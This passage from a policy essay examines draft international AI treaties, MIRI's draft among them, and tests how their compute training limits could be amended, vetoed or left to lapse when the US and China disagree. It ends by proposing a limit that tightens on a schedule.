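A good model for such a test is the IAEA's rule that its board must include the member most advanced in nuclear technology from each of eight regions. The If Anyone Builds It version mentions this rule as a precedent for its own council but doesn't copy it. Half of the council's ten elected seats come up each year, so a newcomer could win one quite soon, though other states might prefer someone else. A seat reserved for any member whose developers came within a year of the best models would remove the need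 for a vote, provided that an independent body measured the gap.

Under the 2023 text, a third state could join and attend the yearly meeting on the same terms as other members. A framework convention would be similarly open. Balakrishnan told the UN that every state needs a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models. But a rising power could join the convention and refuse the protocol that limited its training runs, as the United States did with Kyoto.

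### Disagreement between the two leading powers

The last test is political. The United States wants to lower the limit threefold, for example, and China refuses, or the reverse.

Under MIRI's draft, the proposal fails and the old limit stands. If the Director-General has already made the change, it ends after thirty days. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength, because neither government can weaken the agreement alone under short-term pressure. Consensus does stop either government from raising the number alone, but while methods improve, the same number allows more capable models every year. A government that wants looser limits therefore only has to keep refusing to tighten them. At the threefold annual rate, three years of refusal would be equivalent to a 27-fold increase in the limit.

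Inspectors from both countries must approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which offsets much of this. The government that wanted a lower limit could refuse to approve these runs in either country. This would work until dangerous training needed less than 10^22 FLOP, which would take about four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or two if it fell tenfold. The process would probably be ugly, since each government could retaliate by holding up the other's companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

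The emergency power could cause a dispute. Nothing in the draft stops a Director-General from announcing the same change again after thirty days. Each council member has a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, but it is unclear whether the veto applies during the thirty days. If it doesn't, one official could keep a limit in place indefinitely by renewing it. The council can dismiss the Director-General, but only if both members agree, and the government that liked the change would refuse. And if the two governments couldn't agree on a successor when the Director-General's four-year term ended, nobody could use the emergency power. Drafters could settle these points in a few sentences, for instance by banning renewal without the council's approval and letting a deputy serve until a successor is chosen.

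Under the website version, the majority's decision formally ends the dispute. The losing government might then obey or leave the agreement. Neither country is likely to accept this arrangement in the first place, because it would let six other governments limit its most important industry.

These tests on paper can expose a missing or ambiguous clause, but officials in a real dispute might behave quite differently. A trial negotiation with people who have done such work would be a better test of the same four changes.

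### Delegated power and the default

States can keep a limit current by giving someone the power to change it, but each of them then risks a decision it dislikes. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China give up little because each has a veto, while all other members must accept amendments without a vote. The website version spreads power more widely and would probably lose the United States and China, the two members it needs most. Finke ranks sovereignty second only to accuracy because governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

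Delegated power is easier to accept within stated bounds. An agreement could let its technical body lower the main limit by at most a factor of three a year, with published reasons, and leave larger changes to the council. Governments would then know, before signing, how far the limit could fall each year without the council's approval.

They would still need a rule for when no one can agree. The old limit could stand, as in MIRI's draft. This is the most familiar rule, but it would gradually loosen a compute limit. Alternatively, the agreement could lapse, as in Finke's plan if the members accept neither conditions nor an extension. A deadline forces governments to negotiate, but a state that wants no limits can wait for it to pass. Finke's plan also concerns raising the limit and has no schedule for lowering it. A limit fixed for the full five years would weaken about 243-fold at the threefold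 yearly rate, so the agreement would loosen a great deal before anyone discussed relaxing it.

The remaining option is a limit that tightens on a schedule unless the parties agree to stop it. The government that wants looser limits then has to persuade the other. States consent to every step when they ratify, so they give up less sovereignty than they would to an official with wide discretion. But if training efficiency grows more slowly than forecast, the limit will be too strict, and a government that wants to keep AI weak could refuse to correct it.

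That danger grows with each cut, so the schedule should be short. Three yearly cuts would leave MIRI's main limit above the level where supervision now begins. After the third cut, the limit could stay fixed until the parties agreed on a new schedule. The limit would probably be wrong by less than 27-fold, and the parties would have test results from three years of supervised training runs to help them negotiate.
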